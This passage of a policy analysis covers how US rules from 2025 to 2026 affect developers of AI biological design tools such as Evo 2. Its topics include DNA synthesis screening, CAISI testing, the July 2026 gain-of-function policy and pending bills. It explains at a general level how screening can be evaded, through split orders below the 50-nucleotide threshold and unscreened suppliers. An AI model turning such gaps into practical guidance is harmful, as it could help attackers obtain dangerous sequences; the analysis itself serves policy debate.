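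The committee judged that AI tools could redesign toxins but not create a virus from scratch, because a virus is more complex to design. Many toxins are single proteins, and the models are good at predicting how changing a protein's sequence will affect its shape. A virus has to enter a cell, copy itself, escape the immune system and spread to a new host, and a change that helps with one of these may hinder another. The National Academies found that current models had only a limited ability to predict pathogenesis, the process by which an infection causes disease. Better algorithms alone would not remove this limit, because models also need experimental data connecting viral sequences to what the viruses do.

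The National Academies committee also noted a distinct lack of empirical studies of the biosecurity risks of these tools. Its reassuring conclusion about viruses therefore depended mostly on what the tools and their data evidently lacked, rather than on many tests of people trying and failing to misuse them.

The study recommended a middle course between leaving the tools alone and restricting them broadly. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post on the study, highlights its proposal for conditional oversight, in which the government decides in advance which developments would change the danger and how it will respond. For example, if researchers assembled a large dataset linking viral sequences to how easily the viruses spread, agencies would reassess the models that could learn from it. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, announced the study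 for the Academies under a headline calling for both monitoring and mitigation. The study also encouraged the government to use AI for biosecurity, including to design vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures.

Developers could take the finding that existing tools could not design a virus as a reason to expect lighter rules under any president. If correct, it weakened the case for urgent controls, and a later Democratic administration would also have had to address it. The revocation offered no such assurance, because another president could issue a new order on the first day in office.

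But the finding covered only the tools available at the time, and the committee wanted officials to keep checking it. The phages designed with Evo soon made the part about viruses out of date. A developer that read the study carefully would have expected lighter rules in general, with possible exceptions for models trained on sensitive viral data. It had less reason than before to worry about a compute threshold and more reason to consider what was in its training data.

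The study probably did little to change developers' expectations that spring, because they already had good reason to think that the new administration would not regulate models. The political and scientific signals came within two months of each other and pointed in the same direction, so if a developer relaxed its limits later in 2025, the timing alone could not show which one it was responding to.

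### Evo 2 as a test case

The non-profit Arc Institute released Evo 2 on 19 February 2025, 30 days after the order was revoked. It had built the model with the chip company Nvidia and researchers at Stanford and other universities. Training Evo 2 took an estimated 22 times the compute threshold that the order had set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, as they had with the first Evo. They wrote in their preprint that they did this to reduce the risk of misuse, and that it made the model perform poorly on these viruses. They also published the model's weights, code and training data so that other scientists could use and build on them. Because the data are public, anyone can check whether the viruses are missing, whereas outsiders cannot verify most safety pledges. Later studies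 questioned how well excluding data limits what a model can do once it is openly available.

The exclusion is better evidence of concern about misuse than the same choice was for the first Evo, a model of microbial genomes. Evo 2's training data covered all domains of life, including animals and plants, so the missing viruses left a more obvious gap in a collection otherwise meant to be comprehensive. The viral data would also have been useful to scientists who study human disease, and the developers accepted that loss without any apparent commercial benefit.

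The developers must have chosen Evo 2's training data before the Biden order was revoked on 20 January, so the model's release doesn't show that their restraint survived the end of the federal threat. The Arc Institute said that training took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even if 2,000 of these chips ran at 40 per cent of their full theoretical speed, the largest version alone would have needed about a month. The developers also had to assemble the data beforehand, and test the model and write the paper afterwards, so they probably chose the data by the autumn of 2024. By the time of the revocation, adding the viruses would have meant more training and a later release, which gave the developers a practical reason to leave the data as they were.

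The developers could have changed their minds about the release until they published the weights. Their choice to make the model fully open does not show that the revocation made them less cautious, because they had also released the first Evo openly a year earlier, while the Biden order was in force. For Evo 2, that order would have required at most a report, and because the institute is a non-profit, officials might have had to request it from Nvidia, a partner in the project.

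The institute also had little to gain from preventing a rule, because it gave the model away and so had no sales to lose. Its scientists had other reasons for caution that Trump's revocation did not affect, including their reputation among colleagues, the views of donors and their own worries about misuse.

If the prospect of a federal rule was never an important reason for leaving out the viruses, Evo 2 cannot show what happens when that prospect disappears. A company such as EvolutionaryScale choosing the training data for a new model after January 2025 would be a better test. It would have a product to sell and customers who might want the excluded data back, and it would no longer have much reason to prepare for a federal rule.

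## Mid-2025: the AI Action Plan puts the control on DNA synthesis

Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but in May he renewed one of its biological measures, a requirement that federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In July the White House repeated the requirement in its AI Action Plan, alongside several proposals to help developers build biological models. Neither document requires developers to restrict their models, so the effect on self-imposed limits depends on what developers infer from the documents.

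### From the 2024 framework to Executive Order 14292

OSTP issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening in April 2024, as the Biden order had required. The framework was voluntary for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, but within 180 days agencies were to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers that ignored it therefore risked losing customers. OSTP described screening as a way to reduce the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies", so it already saw DNA synthesis as a place to control risks from AI models.

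Under the September 2024 version of the framework, a supplier had to check every customer's identity. If an order contained a "sequence of concern", the supplier also had to verify that the customer was legitimate. Suppliers attested to their own compliance in a statement that an authorised employee signed and renewed by 1 January each year. They also promised to tell customers if they stopped following the framework. OSTP gave federally funded researchers until April 2025 to comply.

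By then the condition had lost its backing, because the presidential instruction to enforce the framework had gone, whether or not the framework itself still existed. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025), in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, a submission from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, date the framework's rescission to January 2025, three months before suppliers' duties were due to begin. But Trump's May order told OSTP to "revise or replace" the framework, which implies that it was still in place.

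Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. Most of it concerns gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or help it spread. It also gave OSTP until 3 August to produce a new screening framework and added penalties. Every federal life-science grant or contract must now make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses when someone obtains federal money dishonestly. An agency may also treat one scientist's violation as the university's, cut off current funding immediately and bar the university from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

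The order gave OSTP 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to write a strategy that would include screening in "non-federally funded settings". If the government lacked the authority to carry out the strategy, OSTP had to draft a legislative proposal. The White House evidently suspected that it needed Congress to make privately funded companies buy from suppliers that screen orders.

The order does not use the words "artificial intelligence". Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers "scientific research on an infectious agent or toxin" that seeks, for example, to help the agent evade immunity or infect new hosts. This reads more naturally as covering laboratory work, though a lawyer could argue that it also covers training a model to predict immune-evading variants. OSTP's research policy of July 2026 would leave computational work exempt.

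The order also gave developers a reason not to build safeguards too early for expected federal rules, since that work might quickly lose its value. A separate 2024 policy on dangerous pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and federally funded institutions had prepared to implement it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump ordered the policy revised or replaced one day before it was due to start.

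Biosecurity groups liked the order's treatment of DNA synthesis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) praised the administration's "decisive leadership" and urged it to carry out "commonsense" screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed stronger screening, but warned in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

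### The plan's biosecurity actions

The White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends actions to federal agencies and does not bind private developers. The plan justifies revoking the Biden order on the grounds that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On this account, the administration objected to the rules that might have followed as well as to the order itself.

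The plan contains three actions under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity".

| Action | Who has to act | Effect on the builder of a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Require federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with robust screening and customer checks, and enforce this | Funding agencies and the institutions they fund | Applies when a funded builder buys or makes DNA, but does not restrict its model |
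| Develop a way for suppliers to share data about possibly fraudulent or malicious customers | OSTP, with government and industry | None |
| Build and update tests of AI models for national security risks | CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions | Creates no duty, though CAISI could offer to test a model |

The purchasing requirement would apply to all federally funded scientific research, so it would cover more institutions than the May order, which covers only agencies that fund life-science research. A computer science department that ordered DNA to test its model's designs would clearly have to comply. The plan also directs agencies to create enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It does not describe those mechanisms, but the funding penalties in the May order could be used to enforce the requirement on buyers. A supplier that screened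 badly would mainly risk losing its federally funded customers.

Sharing data would help suppliers catch split orders, in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence into fragments, orders them from different suppliers and joins them in the laboratory. Each supplier sees only a harmless-looking piece. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that an independent body run a database of suspicious orders, so that suppliers would not see one another's customers. She thought Congress would probably have to fund the database.

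The plan separately tells CAISI to evaluate "frontier AI systems" for biological and other weapons risks "in partnership with" their developers. This provision comes closest to a control on models, but a developer can decline the partnership. So the builder of a specialised biological model has no duty under any of these provisions unless it takes federal money and orders DNA. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a paper from a weekend research competition, mapped 18 American and British policies against protein-design tools and found the same pattern, with most policies applying only after a model has produced its output.

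The White House had received proposals that went further than the plan. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked it to preserve the screening framework and to have the AI Safety Institute or its successor test models to develop biosecurity standards. NTI also asked for screening and testing, and for research on guardrails for biological AI tools. The plan adopted the requests for screening and testing, but none of its three biosecurity actions provides for guardrail research.

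### Help for people who build biological models

In the plan, the White House also encouraged developers to publish their models. It called the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", but said the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". One reason it gave was that academic scientists often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. Developers could still withhold weights without breaking any federal policy, but could no longer expect official approval for it.

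The plan's proposals on data could matter more for biology, where a shortage of good data limits models. Agencies would give researchers credit in grant applications for datasets released from their earlier work. They would also require federally funded researchers to disclose the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive" datasets that their AI models use, and a federal committee would recommend quality standards for biological training data. The plan does not define "sensitive", so a laboratory that kept data on viral transmission private could look less productive than its competitors unless its funder agreed that the data were dangerous. But mandatory disclosure would make it easier to check a university developer's claim that it had excluded certain viruses from its training data.

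The White House also proposed exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, "to include all biological domains", and called the results a "valuable resource in training future biological foundation models". Viruses fall outside the three domains biologists usually count (bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes), but the programme could still collect viral sequences because samples from soil and animals contain viruses. Hopkins wanted the programme to leave out potential pandemic pathogens or secure the data on them. She also questioned whether the United States should give away the results of an expensive programme if adversaries could use them to train more capable models.

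The White House also recommended investing in automated laboratories that researchers control over the internet, arguing that AI predictions are "of little use" unless scientists can also run more experiments. Hopkins warned that these laboratories reduce the skill needed for an experiment and can produce large datasets for training models. She wanted them to verify samples, log users' work and check who their customers are. If the difficulty of laboratory work is the main protection against dangerous designs, government funding for these laboratories without such checks would weaken that protection.

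### CAISI's new name and its choice of models

On 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the plan appeared, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). The department made CAISI the industry's main contact in government and told it to help write voluntary standards, sign voluntary testing agreements and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI's tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

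Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described it as the institute's core mission "under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competition. For biology, both descriptions are partly right. Biosecurity remained a testing area, but Lutnick's remarks gave developers little reason to expect that a worrying result would lead to a rule.

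CAISI's mission does not clearly exclude specialised biological models, but its wording fits them poorly. The department referred to "commercial AI systems", which describes ESM3 better than the freely released Evo 2. The plan's phrase "frontier AI systems" usually means the largest general-purpose models. The old institute's October 2024 questions had explicitly named chemical and biological models. FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models* reports that one topic was how two models interact.

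Hopkins argued that CAISI should test a "very small" number of biological models, because the data they learn from may give them more worrying abilities than much larger general models have. She wanted CAISI to choose them by training data, generality, compute and ability to work with other models, and then offer their developers help. Her colleague Jassi Pannu had already done a safety evaluation of Evo 2, the largest biological model. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also called for CAISI to test leading design tools, including non-commercial ones.

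CAISI's later announcements concern general models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, but NIST described the work as frontier AI testing and did not mention a specialised biological model.

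That autumn CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Its partnership with the company Scale AI then produced its first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale used to evaluate about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

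Even so, CAISI may test biological tools indirectly. General models can already operate some of them, and the Frontier Model Forum describes such tools as components of increasingly automated workflows. If evaluators gave a chatbot access to Evo 2 and measured what the two could do together, they would learn something about both. But only the chatbot's developer would have agreed to the test, and Evo 2's developers would not have to act on the result.

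### Whether screening makes limits on models unnecessary

The administration had a good practical argument for controlling DNA synthesis and leaving models alone. There are more than a thousand biological models, many free to download, whereas Hopkins and colleagues count just over 30 leading DNA suppliers that had committed to voluntary screening, most of them American. Officials can supervise a few dozen companies more easily than every laboratory with a graphics processor. A design also has to be physically made before it can hurt anyone. Supporters of a lighter approach could therefore accept the plan as a whole. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* approved of it as a roadmap for "private sector-led innovation".

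A developer that accepted this argument might well relax its own limits. Hopkins and colleagues wrote that a new screening framework would assure leading AI laboratories that "downstream biological risks are mitigated". They meant this as an advantage, and they also wanted testing standards for models. But a developer with that assurance could decide that leaving viruses out of its next model would harm vaccine research more than it would improve security.

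CSIS doubted that screening justified so much confidence. Suppliers apply special safeguards to 63 pathogens and toxins on a federal list, or about 150 counting export-controlled items on international orders. Screening for known sequences may miss a new dangerous protein or organism designed by a model. CSIS acknowledged that designing such an organism was "considerably beyond" the best systems, but expected screening lists to fall behind as the tools improved. It also noted that only a handful of design tools had any safeguards.

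A hypothetical example shows when screening can replace a limit on a model. Suppose attackers place 100 dangerous orders, 80 for copies of known sequences and 20 for new designs. If suppliers stop 95 per cent of the copies but only 25 per cent of the designs, 4 copies and 15 designs get through. A limit that prevented half of the designs would stop 10 orders if nobody screened, and 7.5 that suppliers would otherwise miss if they did. If suppliers also stopped 95 per cent of the designs, the limit would stop only 0.5 of an order that they would otherwise miss.

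By this reasoning, the DNA screening in use in 2025 only slightly weakened the safety case for limiting models, because it worked best against sequences that people can find without a design tool. CSIS proposed that OSTP plan for AI-assisted screening that judges a sequence by its function. If that worked, developers would have a much stronger reason to relax their limits. Even then, managed access would keep one advantage because, as Carter and Butchello point out, it provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, whereas a DNA supplier usually sees only the finished sequence.

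Developers who limit themselves for political reasons have different incentives. In Lyon and Maxwell's theory, an industry makes a concession to placate its critics. Here the government made the concession, and the burden fell on DNA suppliers and universities. Critics who had won mandatory screening would have less to gain from campaigning for rules on models, so developers could feel safer from such rules without giving up anything themselves.

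The plan did not fully satisfy the critics. In her guide to it, Hopkins proposed that CAISI identify dangerous biological datasets and that scientists accept managed access to them as a condition of federal funding or computing. She also suggested export controls on the weights of a narrow class of biological models. The funding condition would reach university developers in a way that none of the plan's actions did.

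A developer might also expect the government to regulate models if screening failed. Suppose the developer sees a 30 per cent chance of a serious failure within a few years, and a one-in-three chance that the government would then regulate models. The overall chance of a rule is 10 per cent, half the chance that the invented company needed to justify building its $1 million vetting system early. The developer could also wait for a failure before spending anything, but this would be risky if it had published its weights by then, because an emergency rule would allow little time to comply and the developer could not recall the model.

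In 2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Less than a year earlier, the White House had called release decisions "fundamentally up to the developer". Mythos and Fable are general models, but the administration's sudden action gave a cautious developer of biological tools reason to doubt that the government would always leave release decisions to it.

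CAISI's tests could influence developers without any new rule if courts or customers treated them as normal practice. Hopkins and colleagues cite a RAND report that found AI developers could be liable for harm under existing law, especially if they ignored their industry's best practices. Hopkins and colleagues wanted CAISI to issue biosecurity standards and NIST to accredit outside testers, whose certificates would help a company show that it had been careful. A start-up might then test its protein model to protect itself in court, even if it expected no regulation. The current tests cost so much that small companies and academics may be unable to run them, so a standard based on what the largest AI companies do could leave small developers exposed to liability.

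By October 2025, however, CAISI had issued no standard for how developers should handle a dangerous biological capability. CSIS warned that proposed budget cuts threatened CAISI's work, and Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Developers of biological design tools can hardly adopt a test they have never seen, particularly when CAISI has directed its tests at other kinds of model.

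The argument that screening made limits unnecessary also depended on the government requiring screening. OSTP missed its 3 August 2025 deadline for replacing the framework and did not replace it until November 2026. In those fifteen months, a developer that relaxed its limits because of screening was relying mostly on suppliers' voluntary promises.

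## August 2025 to December 2026: screening becomes policy and computational work stays exempt

Suppliers of synthetic DNA and their customers could not be sure which rules applied while they waited for OSTP's new screening framework. In September 2026, ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still listed a replacement for the old framework as forthcoming. On 2 October, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October suppliers would have to judge sequences by what they do as well as by their resemblance to a government list. Officials had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

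The administration finished its policy on dangerous research in July 2026 and its screening policy in November. Both depend mainly on federal funding, and both apply when somebody plans to make or buy biological material. A developer who works only on a computer has very few duties under either.

### From a design to a laboratory proposal

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the 2024 policy that Trump had halted. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Work on a biological agent falls under this term if it could seriously harm society and if it aims at, produces or carries a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and changing which hosts it can infect. An agency may still fund a project that has only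 the potential to lead to such an outcome, but an independent panel must review it first.

Earlier policies relied mostly on lists of named pathogens. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the new policy could apply to work with any biological agent that might produce the outcomes it specifies. This matters for AI-generated designs because a newly designed virus would not be on any list.

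The policy applies to any proposal that includes plans to create or modify an agent in a way that meets the definition, even if the plans came from a computer. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This exemption explicitly covers developing models and software, and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

Under the July policy, a federally funded laboratory in the United States could repeat the computational work of fine-tuning Evo 2 on human viruses. If it then proposed to make the immune-evading variants that the model identified and test them on cells, it would have to consider whether the experiment was dangerous gain-of-function research, and could lose its funding if it judged this incorrectly.

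The exemption also settles most of the doubt about whether Trump's May 2025 order, Executive Order 14292, covers training a model. A lawyer might have stretched the order's definition of dangerous research that far. A smaller doubt remains about whether universities must still evaluate computational work that the policy doesn't prohibit. Universities that receive federal life-science money must evaluate all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, including work funded by others. The policy counts genomics, proteomics and bioinformatics as life-science research, so a university group building a protein model presumably has to be included in this evaluation. Its work should pass easily, since the definition of a biological agent covers organisms, infectious material, toxins and their components, and a data file is none of these.

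Another passage gives weak support for a duty to withhold model weights. It requires research institutions that receive federal life-science funding to "avoid public release of information compromising national security". A cautious university lawyer could apply this to the weights of a model trained on dangerous viruses, but the passage does not mention models and follows a discussion of how institutions should oversee and report risky experiments.

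Agencies could clear up these points in their guidance to universities, but the policy gives two different deadlines for that guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (mid-January 2027) in another.

OSTP must also convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI overlap, including in silico research. The policy gives this group no deadline, no power to demand information from developers and no duty to publish its findings. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and consider new technology in each review. The group's work could therefore give officials reasons to narrow the exemption, but they would have to rewrite the policy to do so.

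This is less than the Biden administration had planned. Its October 2024 memorandum had called for guidance on in silico research, but Trump rescinded the memorandum six weeks before the July policy appeared. University developers who had expected federal advice on handling risky models instead got an exemption and a monitoring group. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) discusses the policy alongside the Trump administration's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. That aim gave the administration good reason not to restrict the models themselves.

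### Foreign partners and private money

The exception for entities of concern is the only place where the July policy clearly restricts computational work. It applies to research in a country of concern, and to research anywhere else abroad by a listed institution or person. Four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, had until 17 November to draw up the list. Listed institutions and people cannot receive federal money for life-science research abroad, even if the research consists only of writing software.

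A university laboratory that wanted to train a DNA model with a partner overseas would therefore have to check the list first. A listed scientist working inside the United States does not seem to trigger the exception, because the definition depends on where the work takes place. The rule gives developers a reason to choose their partners carefully, but no reason to leave viruses out of the training data or withhold the model. The partner could still download an open model once it was published, so the restriction offers little protection against misuse of models like Evo 2.

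For institutions without federal funding, the U.S. government instead "strongly encouraged" equivalent oversight if they do the kinds of research covered by the policy, and warned that failing to set it up might affect their eligibility for later grants and contracts. This changes almost nothing for a start-up that trains models and never handles pathogens. A company that has its own virus laboratory and hopes for a defence contract has more reason to comply.

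According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would need "additional statutory action", and a working group would explore regulation and legislation for privately funded research. Any such law would probably start from the same definition, which depends on a biological agent, so it could bring private laboratories under federal rules without covering private developers of models.

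### The November 2026 screening policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". This is the policy's main requirement, and it also covers purchases of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the laboratory.

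To be certified, a supplier has to do the following:

- Run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, through a screening system that NIST has verified.
- Verify its customers.
- Report flagged orders.
- Keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST also writes the standards, maintains the list and the algorithm for identifying sequences of concern, and tests suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance.

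The penalties follow those in the May 2025 order, so a university can still lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years because of one researcher's violation. That funding is worth far more than a single DNA order, so universities will probably control purchasing centrally rather than leave compliance to each laboratory.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. They would therefore be fully in force by about 11 October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI also notes that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST falls behind, universities will have no verified suppliers to buy from, and the White House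 will presumably have to postpone the deadline or accept something less than verification.

NSTM-6 applies only to recipients of life-science funding, whereas the AI Action Plan called for screening by every institution with federal research funding. The narrower scope may make little difference at large universities, most of which have life-science grants, but an engineering institute that designs proteins with money from other federal programmes might not be covered.

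The Congressional Research Service updated its briefing eleven days after NSTM-6 appeared. It found that the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on the developers of biological design tools or of AI models that support them. The qualification is sensible, because many developers are also customers. The Institute for Protein Design, for example, has to comply when it orders DNA to test a protein, whether it designed the protein with software or by hand.

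NSTM-6 may still affect models indirectly. Customers whose orders are flagged have to explain them and wait, and newly designed proteins may cause more false alarms than familiar ones. A company that sells designs could save its customers this trouble by checking the designs with the same kind of screening software before they order, which would be a self-imposed limit with a commercial motive. This incentive applies to tools that companies run as a service, and hardly at all to models that users download.

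### How much the screening policy leaves open

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from suppliers that do not screen. One aim of NSTM-6 is to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for achieving it. Suppliers that serve both universities and private customers may decide it is simpler to screen every customer. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut those that do.

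Esvelt also worried about split orders made up of pieces below the 50-nucleotide minimum. A 1,000-nucleotide gene would take at least 21 such pieces, and more in practice because the pieces usually have to overlap. Joining that many was long a serious obstacle. But *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes new methods for assembling genomes from short fragments, and concludes that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself.

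Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA screening, called NSTM-6 "a big step", so its doubts about screening carry some weight. It thinks AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers improve them. It also accepts that screening could one day become less reliable than it had hoped, in which case it would fund other work. It is already starting a programme on other physical controls, such as checks by contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

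Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised further problems in the same *Science* reporting. The new requirements for benchtop machines do not apply to the many already in use, and manufacturers are free to ignore the policy's suggestion to buy these back. Scientists can also alter a pathogen's DNA without having any of it synthesised from scratch. And the policy applies only in the United States. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes that the two governments discuss screening in their talks on AI.

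Because of these gaps, NSTM-6 protects better against careless purchases by funded laboratories than against a determined attacker. How well it protects against new designs depends on an algorithm that NIST has yet to apply across the industry, and NTI wants Congress to authorise tests with AI-designed sequences. A developer who wants to drop a safeguard because they expect suppliers to catch anything dangerous would do better to wait for the results of those tests.

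### The June letter

Five months before NSTM-6 appeared, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for more binding measures, namely mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA and mandatory record-keeping. FAI helped organise the letter. According to its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Nobel laureates, life scientists, national security specialists from both parties and the leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

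Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, is the clearest example of a developer of biological design tools among the organisations FAI names. The other three AI companies are known mainly for general-purpose models.

The signatories asked Congress in their letter to make screening compulsory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. The duty would fall on DNA suppliers and equipment makers, which ChinaTalk counts among the proposal's advantages because it would place very little burden on AI developers. The DNA manufacturers who signed, however, were asking Congress to regulate their own industry. Many already screened voluntarily and were competing with firms that did not, so a law would bind their rivals too.

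At least one signatory of the letter, Anthropic, supported rules for models as well as for DNA. According to the Congressional Research Service, a framework Anthropic proposed that month would require developers of frontier models to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The framework would probably not apply to a university laboratory with a small protein model, because such a laboratory is unlikely to be a frontier developer.

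### Bills that Congress has not passed

A law could apply to private buyers of DNA and outlast a change of president. Several bills in the 119th Congress would have done part of this, and a few touched on biological data or AI models.

| Bill | Main proposal | What it could mean for the builder of a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | The Commerce Department would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers | Checks on its DNA orders, even if it has no federal funding |
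| H.R. 10197 | A House bill on DNA screening | Similar checks |
| S. 3952 | NIST would develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and Congress would address its use to develop biological and other threats | Possible tests or standards for models |
| S. 4069 | NIST would set standards to make biological datasets ready for use in AI | Better training data |
| H.R. 10568 and S. 5522 | The federal cybersecurity agency would oversee the protection of genetic data systems | Tighter security around some databases |

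Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on 29 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would cover every supplier selling to customers in the United States and provide for audits and adversarial tests. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from Representatives Pfluger and Houlahan, apparently H.R. 10197, as narrower.

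S. 3741 would also require the executive branch to assess all federal authority over biosecurity, plan how to fill the gaps and start carrying out the plan as far as existing law allowed. The assessment could identify biological design tools as a gap. However, existing law gives agencies little power over what data private developers train on or whether they publish weights, so officials would probably need new legislation before they could do much about it.

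Of the bills in the table, S. 3952 comes closest to regulating models, but the Congressional Research Service describes standards and evaluation tools from NIST, which normally writes voluntary standards. The two bills on genetic data, summarised in Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026), would protect databases against malicious actors but would not set rules on which sequences a developer may use for training. Across these bills, Congress treats biological data mainly as a resource to improve and guard.

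None of these bills had become law by mid-November. On 12 November NTI urged the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine them into one bill and try to pass it early in the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. NTI wants the Commerce Department to issue binding screening rules within a year of enactment. On that timetable, private buyers of DNA would face federal rules in early 2028 at the earliest.

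It is hard to judge whether legislation will pass. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes unusual agreement among both parties and the industry, but also gridlock in Congress. NSTM-6 gives legislators a working system to extend to private buyers, but some may decide that the White House has already solved the problem.

### General AI rules and specialised models

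In the summer of 2026, the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a general model, and later lifted the ban. It was the most forceful federal action against an AI model that year. Officials could in principle try the same with a biological model whose owner keeps the weights private, such as the largest version of ESM3. Their position would be much weaker with Evo 2, because anyone can already download it and the export rules exempt most public software.

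In September 2026 the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Two of the signatories have worked on biological models, Google on AlphaFold and Nvidia on Evo 2, and could choose to include these models in their new controls. The start-ups, non-profit institutes and universities that build most of the specialised tools are not parties to the accord.

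Later executive action has also concerned other risks. A November summary on Newsroom America mentions a White House AI task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. The recommendations do not address biology, though they might eventually affect how courts treat developers in general.

State laws on frontier AI mostly don't cover specialised models, because those models are too small. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was also the general threshold in Biden's order. Training ESM3 and Evo 2 took far fewer. The California law also covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets frontier models.

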